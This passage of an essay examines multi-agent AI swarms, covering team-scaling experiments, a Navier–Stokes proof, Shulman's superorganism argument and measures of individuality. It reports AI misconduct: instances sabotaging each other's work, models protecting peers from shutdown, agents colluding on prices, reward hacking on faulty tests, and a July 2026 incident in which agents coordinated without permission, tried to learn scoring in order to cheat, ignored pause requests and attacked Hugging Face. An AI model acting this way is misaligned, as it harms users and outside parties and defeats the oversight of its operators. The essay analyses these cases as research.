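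The figures for 10,000 agents assume that λ stays the same however large the group gets, which may be optimistic. According to Understanding AI, the tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 showed the biggest improvement between one agent and ten, and much smaller ones after that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes more generally that adding agents speeds up the work, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

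Better training could raise λ. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) predicted that companies would train models to coordinate instead of writing out a fixed role for each agent. OpenAI has since made this change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that forecasts of very fast AI-driven progress depend on how quickly technology improves our ability to do research in parallel. But λ only describes tasks that a lone agent would eventually finish, so it can't be used to determine whether some tasks require a group.

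### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether the speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time under these equations. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to a group of about 10,000 agents, which found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

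The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that language models produce, and sent 2.7 million messages. On average, they wrote 48,000 tokens per message, about the length of a short novel. They spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on communicating.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a breakdown. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others.

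Noam Brown, the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work, gave most of the credit to the new model behind the agents. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview that Understanding AI quotes. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

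If λ were 0.6 even for a group this large, one agent would have needed about two and a half years for the same work, and 1,000 agents about two weeks. This rough estimate assumes that the lone agent would never get permanently stuck. Brown's judgement carries some weight because he has little reason to play down his own field. Still, without a comparison run, nobody knows how much the swarm contributed beyond speed.

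### Teams that beat a lone agent with more time

Smaller experiments can include the comparison that OpenAI couldn't afford. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, tested agents on 25 simple grid games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, goal and controls by trying things. All the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams had no leader or assigned roles, but their members could post results and failures in a shared log. An attempt counted as a success if any agent in the group finished the whole game.

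| Group size | Success with communication | Success without it | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

None of the 64 agents that tried the game LP85 alone solved it, but teams of five solved it in 65 per cent of their attempts. To test whether a lone agent just needed more moves, Park and colleagues gave one as many moves as a whole team. It cleared each level in at most 10 per cent of its trials. This is the best evidence so far that a group of agents can do something its members can't do alone, although a lone agent with fifty times the moves might still solve the game.

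They explain the advantage by the way progress accumulates. Suppose a puzzle has two steps. One agent would take an hour on the first step and nine on the second, and another would take eight hours and then two. Each needs ten hours alone. If they share their progress, they need only one hour for the first step and two for the second, so they finish in three. In general,

time for the best independent agent = the smallest, over agents, of (total time for all steps)

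time for a team = the total, over steps, of (the smallest time any agent takes)

In this model, a team can't be slower, because it gets the fastest agent at every step. If there is only one step, the two times are equal, so communication brings no advantage.

The simplest version of the model assumes that time already spent on a step brings an agent no closer to solving it. A team of five is then five times as fast as one agent on average, and one agent given five times as long is as likely to finish as the team. This explains the team's speed, but not why the lone agent with five times the moves did so badly on LP85. That agent probably misread the game and kept acting on the misreading, while a team had other members with different guesses.

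*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) found a similar pattern when a lone agent and a team each had 20 hours to speed up the software that runs a language model. The lone agent's later changes were mostly small adjustments, while the team kept finding larger improvements. But the team spent $509 and the lone agent only $200, so the extra spending may explain some of the difference.

Park and colleagues' packing task shows how members can build on each other's work. Agents wrote programs to fit irregular shapes into as small a box as possible. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most filled squares, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough for a more thorough search. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box.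 The pieces now filled 94.5 per cent of the box on average, compared with 88.3 per cent for the best of 60 agents working alone. (There were 20 teams of three, so both sides used 60 agents.)

In another task, four agents tried to beat the smallest known program for recognising handwritten digits. One agent had fallen behind the team's best design, but took the lead by combining its own design with part of a teammate's. The team's final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best by a person and 3,160 for the best by four agents working independently.

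The advantage has limits. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games even once, and on seven games they made slightly less progress than independent agents. They also used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents. When each member had only a fifth of the usual moves, the team did worse than one agent with the full allowance. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games, so a task that "no single agent can do" may only be beyond agents running a particular model. That supports Brown's view that a better model matters more than a bigger team.

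### When communication doesn't pay

The packing agents could check their score at any time, so they knew which ideas were worth copying. Park and colleagues also tested agents on 89 computer tasks in which they often couldn't tell whether a partial solution was any good. Pairs that worked together succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for two agents working separately when a success by either counted. The trial was small, but the result fits the explanation that sharing progress helps only if agents can recognise it.

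Other comparisons have mixed results. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant difference between a team and one agent on simulated household tasks when both used the same amount of computing. Even with two to three times the computing, the team only matched the single agent, with both scoring 73.9 per cent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams did beat a single agent, at a higher cost, but gained most on easy tasks. By contrast, in Park and colleagues' games the advantage was largest for complete solutions, which were the hardest to reach. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes groups of limited agents that bid for work and beat a more powerful system working alone on several tasks. A better model doesn't always win, and the result seems to depend a lot on the task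 and on how the group works.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a comparison that can easily mislead. Anthropic had 45 agents, each with its own virtual computer, search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They discussed their work on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Anthropic compared this group with independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code. Both groups ran Claude Mythos Preview.

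| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

Much of the swarm's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency may have come from choosing where to search. The independent agents had instructions to search the core code, but about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Anthropic could have given independent agents the same freedom to choose where to search.

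Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The swarm used four times as many tokens as the independent agents but missed nine flaws that they found, so it makes sense to run both when the goal is to find as many flaws as possible. The choice of model also mattered, since a coordinating swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

### Work that depends on other agents' work

If one agent searching for flaws misses one, the others can carry on as before, but in most large projects one agent's mistake is more likely to disrupt the others' work. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Some swarms formed their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had a "CEO" that assigned the work, but how they were organized made little difference.

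The models failed in different ways. With 80 agents, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 swarm proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 swarm proposed 980, but both added few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents added most of their changes, but mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and completed most of their changes. Working separately avoids conflicts, but it is a fairly weak kind of teamwork and can't produce a game whose parts fit together.

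Organising agents better can help, even if giving them job titles doesn't. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, asked swarms of agents to rebuild a widely used database program from its 835-page manual. Running on Grok 4.5, Cursor's old swarm produced more than 70,000 conflicting changes before staff paused it within two hours. A redesigned swarm produced fewer than a thousand in four hours and passed 80 per cent of a hidden test suite.

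In the new design, planning agents divide up the work and record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts. These rules are partly built into the software that stores the code, which may be why they worked better than Anthropic's instructions to take on roles. Cursor found that a well-organised swarm did better than a badly organised one, but it did not grade a lone agent on the same tests, so we can't tell from its figures whether either swarm is better than one agent.

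### Facts that the group fails to pool

Suppose four agents are choosing between two candidates for a job. All of them know that Maria has the better degree and the more impressive references. Each also knows of a serious complaint against her that the other three don't know about. Together they know enough to choose the other candidate, but if they discuss only what they all know, they will choose Maria.

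Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind, with 400 trials for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random between the two options. Groups of people make the same mistake, because they tend to talk about what everyone knows and don't press a fact that goes against the consensus.

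Making agents trust each other more wouldn't be enough, because an agent that believes every unusual report will do well when a colleague has the decisive fact but badly when the colleague is lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

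Dividing information can work well if the parts of the problem are fairly separate. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team of agents planned routes on two floors, with each agent seeing only its own floor. The team met the targets on both floors in 19 runs, compared with 9 for a single agent that saw everything and struggled with the size of the task. Each floor could have its own plan, so no agent needed a decisive fact about the other floor, whereas in the hiring example every private fact bears on the same choice.

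### Why similar agents fail together

Instances of one model often respond to the same instruction in the same way, particularly if they also have the same tools and background information, whereas people usually respond differently. In an early version of Anthropic's game project, 18 of 30 agents named their part of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm to create impressive things, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

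When many agents make the same mistake, they can bring down a whole system. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. Many of them repeatedly checked whether there was room, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent doing this would be a nuisance, but when most of them do it, hardly any can get work done.

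Similar agents don't necessarily cooperate, either. In a repeated game that rewards mutual trust but tempts each player to cheat, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, so they all did badly. But in a pricing game, similarity helped the agents at their customers' expense. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

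Conformity also reduces the value of extra attempts, for the same reason that correlated guesses make a crowd's average less accurate. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten independent agents succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the ten agents try only two ideas between them, they are equivalent to two agents, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

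Park and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling each agent to choose an approach no teammate had claimed. They let agents adopt a teammate's method only if it was clearly better, and asked any that did to keep one difference of their own. OpenAI likewise encouraged its Navier–Stokes groups to explore different approaches before it passed ideas between them.

Dividing agents into smaller teams can also protect variety and, up to a point, make the whole network better at solving problems. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared ten separate teams of ten agents with one team of 100. The best of the ten teams beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. But across 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27 per cent higher on average than 100 independent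 agents.

Large groups can also split. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game, studied by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones divided into opposed camps whose members confirmed each other's view. The best number will surely vary from task to task, but in this game adding agents could make the group worse even though each one brought new evidence.

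### Tools left for others and networks without a task

Agents can build on each other's work without talking to each other. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT in which agents gather materials and build machines that must survive drought, pollution and storms. The agents start out identical, but some become explorers while others build or maintain machines, and they change roles as the settlement develops. Most reuse of technology began when an agent saw a machine that another had left behind, which is a form of stigmergy (coordination through traces left in the environment, such as scent trails).

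The experiment had four versions, according to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site. In one, 200 agents could talk, trade and teach each other. In another, they couldn't talk but could copy existing tools and programs. In the third, they couldn't copy either and saw only the physical changes others had made. In the fourth, the researchers put 100 agents in 100 separate worlds and selected the best results. They then removed all the agents and measured how well the machines kept working through new disasters.

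The shared world scored 0.0446 even without talking or copying, about 25 per cent above the 0.0356 for the separate worlds. The shared world also had twice as many agents in this comparison, which may explain some of the difference. Lone agents remained competitive at making the single best machine, but the group produced a wider range of machines that held up better together.

Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated world, also built up a collective memory by making and reusing objects. They cooperated more when resources were scarce and were more likely to fight over territory when resources were plentiful. Being connected was therefore not enough to make them cooperate, because they also needed a reason from their environment.

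Moltbook, a popular social network for AI agents, connects its members without giving them a common problem to solve. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that agents in such communities communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can see from the text how they influence each other. But a long exchange of posts is no more evidence of joint problem solving among agents than it is among people. *Multi-Agent Systems* reports polarisation and herd behaviour in OASIS, a simulated social network that can hold a million agents. These are group effects, but they are not examples of problem solving.

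A better test of Moltbook would give its members a structured task, as *Superminds Test* advises. Researchers could give each of a hundred agents one clue to a puzzle, then see whether the network found the answer as reliably as one agent with all the clues. In most of Anthropic's groups, four agents asked to make a decision together failed to pool the facts they held, so a hundred agents with no shared task would probably do worse.

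## Whether copies of one AI act as a superorganism

Most of the groups in those experiments consisted of instances of one model. Exact copies seem better suited to forming a superorganism than any insect, since even sister bees have to police each other because they share only some of their genes. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copied brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate human brains closely enough to do people's jobs, would tend to form superorganisms. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

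### Shulman's argument

The argument begins with what a group gains if its members accept deletion. Suppose an emulated accountant does her best work in the first hour of the morning. Her employer could save her state then, start a copy for each tax return, and delete the copy when it finishes. Shulman thought this could multiply output on short tasks several times over. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An accountant who regards deletion as death would try to escape, unlike one who accepts it for the group's sake.

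Some people might accept deletion because they believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so that losing one copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A few such people would be enough, because employers could copy them as often as they liked.

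Copies made from one saved state also start with the same motives. An employer could test an AI accountant's loyalty thoroughly once and then rely on it in every copy. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before their values changed too much.

Competition then spreads these groups. People will keep copying emulations as long as each copy earns more than its hardware costs, so wages and hardware costs converge. Suppose both settle at $1 an hour. A lineage that produces $1.20 worth of work an hour can offer $1.10 for hardware, and emulations that produce only $1 can no longer afford to run. A country could ban such groups, but Shulman expected that country to fall behind rivals that allowed them, perhaps within weeks. He concluded that superorganisms would come to dominate unless a "singleton", a worldwide authority, controlled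 the competition.

Superorganisms might help to create that authority. Two states that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides, and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman recognised that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

### What carries over to AI models

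AI models fit the premise about copying very well, because a company can start a fresh instance for every task and end it afterwards without asking for its consent. But this weakens a later step in Shulman's argument, that superorganisms win because their rivals refuse deletion. If every company's instances are equally disposable, no company gains an advantage from deleting them freely.

However, models don't always go along with shutdown. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes a study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight leading models acted to protect another model from being shut down. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models learn from human data and that humans are protective by default. If this habit interfered with work, companies would have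 a reason to prefer models without it. They would then be selecting for acceptance of shutdown, which is only part of what Shulman had in mind, because a model can accept shutdown without caring about its copies.

AI models also face a different market from Shulman's emulations, which depend on their own wages to pay for hardware. AI companies decide how many instances to run, and customers decide which models to pay for. A customer booking a flight doesn't benefit when her agent stops to help other instances. Competition therefore favours devotion to the group only when it benefits the customer, such as when she is paying for a swarm of instances.

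### Same weights, different instructions

Shulman's copies share motives because they are copied from the same saved state. Instances of an AI model share weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. In this they resemble clones, for which Hamilton's rule favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. But an instance gets much of its purpose from its instructions, and two instances can receive opposite instructions.

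Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one instance shut the others out by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. In some runs, all but one instance gave up. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one instance had first won by force and then reversed its actions.

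Identical weights did not give these instances a common aim. The truces are better evidence that newer models can recognise conflicting instructions and stop fighting over them. In many of these runs, the instances apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to find the best-performing programming language. The instance working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the work their users had assigned. This looks more like a settlement between rivals than cooperation within a single organism, and such settlements can come at a user's expense.

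Copies might cooperate more if they knew they were copies. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own model family better, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse. The name an agent was given mattered more than the model behind it. In one test, Claude shared resources with another agent 51 per cent of the time when that agent was GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent of the time when it was Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5. A group that relied on this preference would be easy for outsiders to join.

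There is also a selfish reason to cooperate with a copy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose they get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they cheat, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. If the other player will make the same choice with probability *b* and will otherwise cheat, then

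expected points from cooperating = 2*b*

expected points from cheating = 1

so cooperation pays if *b* is more than a half. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was to them. Six models always cheated at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and in most cases they reasoned about their own gain. GPT 5.4 mini cheated even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and less as similarity rose further, which is hard to explain on any theory. Each result came from only ten trials. Kundu and colleagues add that an agent will rarely meet an exact copy of itself, because the two would need the same instructions and software as well as the same model.

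### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves, although the company meant them to work separately. Some risked their own tasks for what they called the collective, and about 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

One explanation is loyalty to the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, describes "peer altruism" among the agents. They often took on jobs that did nothing for their own tasks instead of leaving the work to others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who was not one of the investigators, told Gizmodo that he would not have expected this a year earlier (*How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*).

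Self-interest also explains much of it. Cotra reports that most of the attackers wanted to find out how OpenAI would score them, so that they could cheat without failing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An agent with a hopeless task loses little by helping others and may learn something useful. Many of the volunteers for risky experiments thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing forbidden answers, so their volunteering is weak evidence of altruism. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

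King (2026), in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, argued that even agents with something to lose could have selfish reasons to join a plan that sacrifices one of them. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a test. An experiment would raise this to 30 per cent for everyone except the agent that runs it, which is sure to fail. If they draw lots to decide who runs it, each agent's chance of passing before the draw is 0.99 × 30 per cent, or 29.7 per cent, so they should all agree.

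But once the draw is made, the loser would do better to back out. After a commenter pointed out that common training methods teach agents to do this, King gave up much of the argument and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

### Training agents to cooperate

OpenAI found that some agents had started contacting each other without permission during training. It believes the habit spread from exercises that trained agents to work together. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (dactyl, 2026) suggests more specifically that OpenAI rewarded agents for their group's total score.

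Suppose five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, and training rewards every agent with the number of tasks the group solves. On average, the group solves 5 × 0.2 = 1. If one agent abandons its own task to find a method that raises the other four's chances to 50 per cent, the average becomes 4 × 0.5 = 2. That agent's average reward doubles even though it failed its own task, so training reinforces its willingness to fail in order to help. It may then do the same in a test where the agents don't share a score. This would also explain why some agents stayed to help after finishing their own tasks, which self-interest doesn't explain well.

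OpenAI has not confirmed that it used a shared reward for this model. It did use team rewards years earlier, in its hide-and-seek experiment and when it trained programs to play the video game Dota 2.

A commenter on dactyl's post proposed a simpler explanation, that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings, as ants follow scent trails. If so, agents should sacrifice themselves when another agent tells them to, whereas agents that had learned to serve a group score should do so when the group stands to gain. There are examples of both. One agent stopped because it doubted that an action was allowed, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Another, which still had a chance of passing, weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and called off its experiment.

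*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced parts of the incident and found that agents contacted others much more often when one line in their instructions told them they had been trained to collaborate. This is crude evidence for the training explanation, because telling agents they were trained to collaborate is not the same as training them to do it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how easily the effect of instructions can be mistaken for a group effect. When agents worked alone on programming problems with a faulty test, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The paper traces the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

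Training probably best explains why the OpenAI agents were so ready to cooperate, and hopeless tasks help explain why so many had little to lose. These explanations wouldn't disqualify the agents as a superorganism. Natural selection produced the devotion of worker ants, and an ant colony counts as a superorganism whether or not its ants feel loyal.

But being copies explains rather little, since Anthropic's instances were copies too, and they fought. An important difference is that only one of Anthropic's instances could get its way, whereas one OpenAI agent could pass its test without making another fail. The OpenAI agents also ran on at least two different models, so they weren't all copies of one another.

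### Whether "swarm" is the right word

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a beehive, which he suggests may be "better viewed as having one single mind". Several critics think this language is misleading. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, initially argued that a swarm is just a way to manage prompts, in which a program with a long task hands parts of it to other programs so that no single prompt gets too cluttered. This is a fair description of many commercial swarms, but not of the July incident, in which OpenAI had started hundreds of separate agents and they found each other. Newport added a correction on 1 September 2026.

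Newport's other, stronger objection is that an agent that writes about sacrifice may be repeating a familiar plot. AI models were trained on many stories about rebellious machines, and their written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached a decision. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, adds that the agents could behave as they did without feeling loyalty or fearing death, and that talk of conspiracies draws attention away from OpenAI's own failures.

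*When models identify as a swarm* suggests that agents which read messages about "the swarm" may start to describe themselves as members and act like members, then write more such messages. Researchers could test this by replacing "swarm" with "other agents" in the messages and checking whether fewer agents volunteer for risky work. The post acknowledges that the agents may also have been trading favours, which wouldn't require a shared identity.

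The agents' behavior is better evidence than what they called themselves. They divided up work and followed each other's plans, but they got in each other's way, and one group ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". If an organism is defined by high cooperation and very little conflict, the swarm came closer to being one than Anthropic's quarrelling instances did, but it held together for only days, much less than a colony's lifetime.

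### Counting copies that don't compete as one AI

Another proposal doesn't depend on loyalty. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, counts any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By this definition, any number of instances working towards the same end are parts of one AI. The article treats whether to call them one AI or many as more a question of words than of substance, because AI systems didn't evolve with clear boundaries between individuals.

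This definition is useful for judging whether AI systems would hold each other in check. If a million instances never oppose each other, it makes little practical difference whether they are one agent or a million allies. The definition is also less demanding than Shulman's, since instances can avoid competing without being willing to give anything up.

Counting agents by whether they compete gives odd answers, though. Anthropic's three instances would be three AIs while they fought and perhaps one after a truce, even though the model hadn't changed. Companies that form a cartel also stop competing on price, but they remain separate companies with separate owners. Instances can also avoid competing without sharing a goal, as when one translates a recipe in Lisbon while another corrects an invoice in Oslo.

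The criterion also describes only how instances behave in a given situation. An auditor who uses one instance to check another needs to know beforehand whether they would side with each other. She couldn't learn this by watching them work peacefully on separate jobs, because Anthropic's instances began to fight only when their instructions clashed.

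## Where one subject ends and another begins

Whether Anthropic's quarrelling instances were three AIs or one depends partly on what we count. In a rowing eight with a cox, the boat, oars and crew move together as one system. The crew may also be one agent, because it has a race plan and adjusts its stroke to carry it out. But the crew has nine minds, and each would feel the cold water if the boat capsized.

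Where a subject ends depends on whether the subject is a system, an agent or a conscious mind. A system includes the parts that work together, an agent includes whatever pursues one set of goals, and a conscious mind includes whatever shares one set of experiences. Evidence that people and computers form one system is not yet evidence that they form one agent, let alone that they share a mind.

### What separates a system from its surroundings

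The crew of a submerged submarine can't see the sea. It affects them only through the sonar, and they affect it only through the rudder and propeller. Somebody with a full record of the sonar readings and the rudder and propeller settings would learn nothing more about the sea from the captain's thoughts. The sonar, rudder and propeller form a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If *i* stands for the states inside, *e* for those outside and *b* for the blanket, then

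P(*i*, *e* | *b*) = P(*i* | *b*) × P(*e* | *b*)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets for use in statistical models, where anyone predicting a variable needs to know only the variables in its blanket. Supporters of the free energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, treat the blanket as the boundary of a real thing. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* states that every living system has a blanket, because otherwise nobody could distinguish the system from its environment.

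Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. Baltieri (2021), one of the co-authors, distinguishes Pearl's use of blankets as tools from later work that seems to treat them as real boundaries. Suppose a modeller notices that the sea also cools the cabin through the hull, and adds temperature to the model. The hull is now part of the blanket, although the submarine hasn't changed. A defender could answer that the first model was incomplete, but every model leaves something out.

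Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the two uses lie on a continuum. Even if they are right, Markov blankets are too common to pick out the subjects. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as an almost endless series of blankets within blankets. An AI instance has an unusually neat blanket because everything reaches it as input and leaves it as output, but a spreadsheet has one for the same reason.

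Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, offer a way to measure individuality that doesn't rely on a membrane or any other physical edge. They propose that individuals carry information from their past into their future, and that some do so more than others. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces our uncertainty about X, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If S is a system's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of its environment, they define

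A* = I(S′; S), how well the system's present predicts its future

A = I(S′; S | E), how much its present adds if we already know the environment

nC = I(S′; E | S), how much the environment adds if we already know the system's present

Suppose three lights each start on or off at random. Once a minute, a passer-by tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button.

| Light | What happens next | A* | A | nC |
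|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | It stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doorbell | It is on if he presses the button and off if he doesn't | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toggle | It switches if he presses the button and stays as it is if he doesn't | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed light copies its own past, the doorbell light copies its environment, and the toggle light depends on both. If we know only that the toggle light is on, we can't tell whether it will be on in a minute, so A* is 0. If we also know whether the passer-by pressed the button, we can be certain, so A is 1. Krakauer and colleagues associate A* with organisms and A with colonies, such as microbes that persist through constant exchange with their surroundings.

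The scores depend on the passer-by's habits as well as the wiring. If he pressed the button every minute, the toggle light would alternate between on and off, and its A* would rise from 0 to 1 with no change to its wiring. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) makes this criticism in general terms and measures the mechanism itself instead.

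A more serious problem for the global brain is that A* and A never fall as the system gets bigger. We could start with one server and add its data centre, its users and eventually the whole planet without lowering either measure. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stopping rule, under which a group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding any other species makes the prediction worse. Until somebody applies a rule like this to the internet, the theory gives no reason to place the boundary around the whole network.

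No measure of content can tell identical copies apart. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, separates them by asking what happens if someone changes one of them. If the change affects that copy's future but not the other's, they are two individuals. He develops the idea for cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one simple rule, and proves that under a particular rule a single pattern splits into four individuals.

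His test works well for AI. If an engineer edits one instance's record, that instance will write something different, but an identical instance in another conversation won't. If the two exchange messages, the change can spread between them, and they become less separate.

### When a group has goals of its own

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group of people is an agent in its own right, and part of their answer comes from a problem with voting. Suppose three directors of a bakery have agreed to buy a second oven if and only if demand will grow and that growth would overload their current oven.

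| | Will demand grow? | Would growth overload the oven? | Buy a second one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

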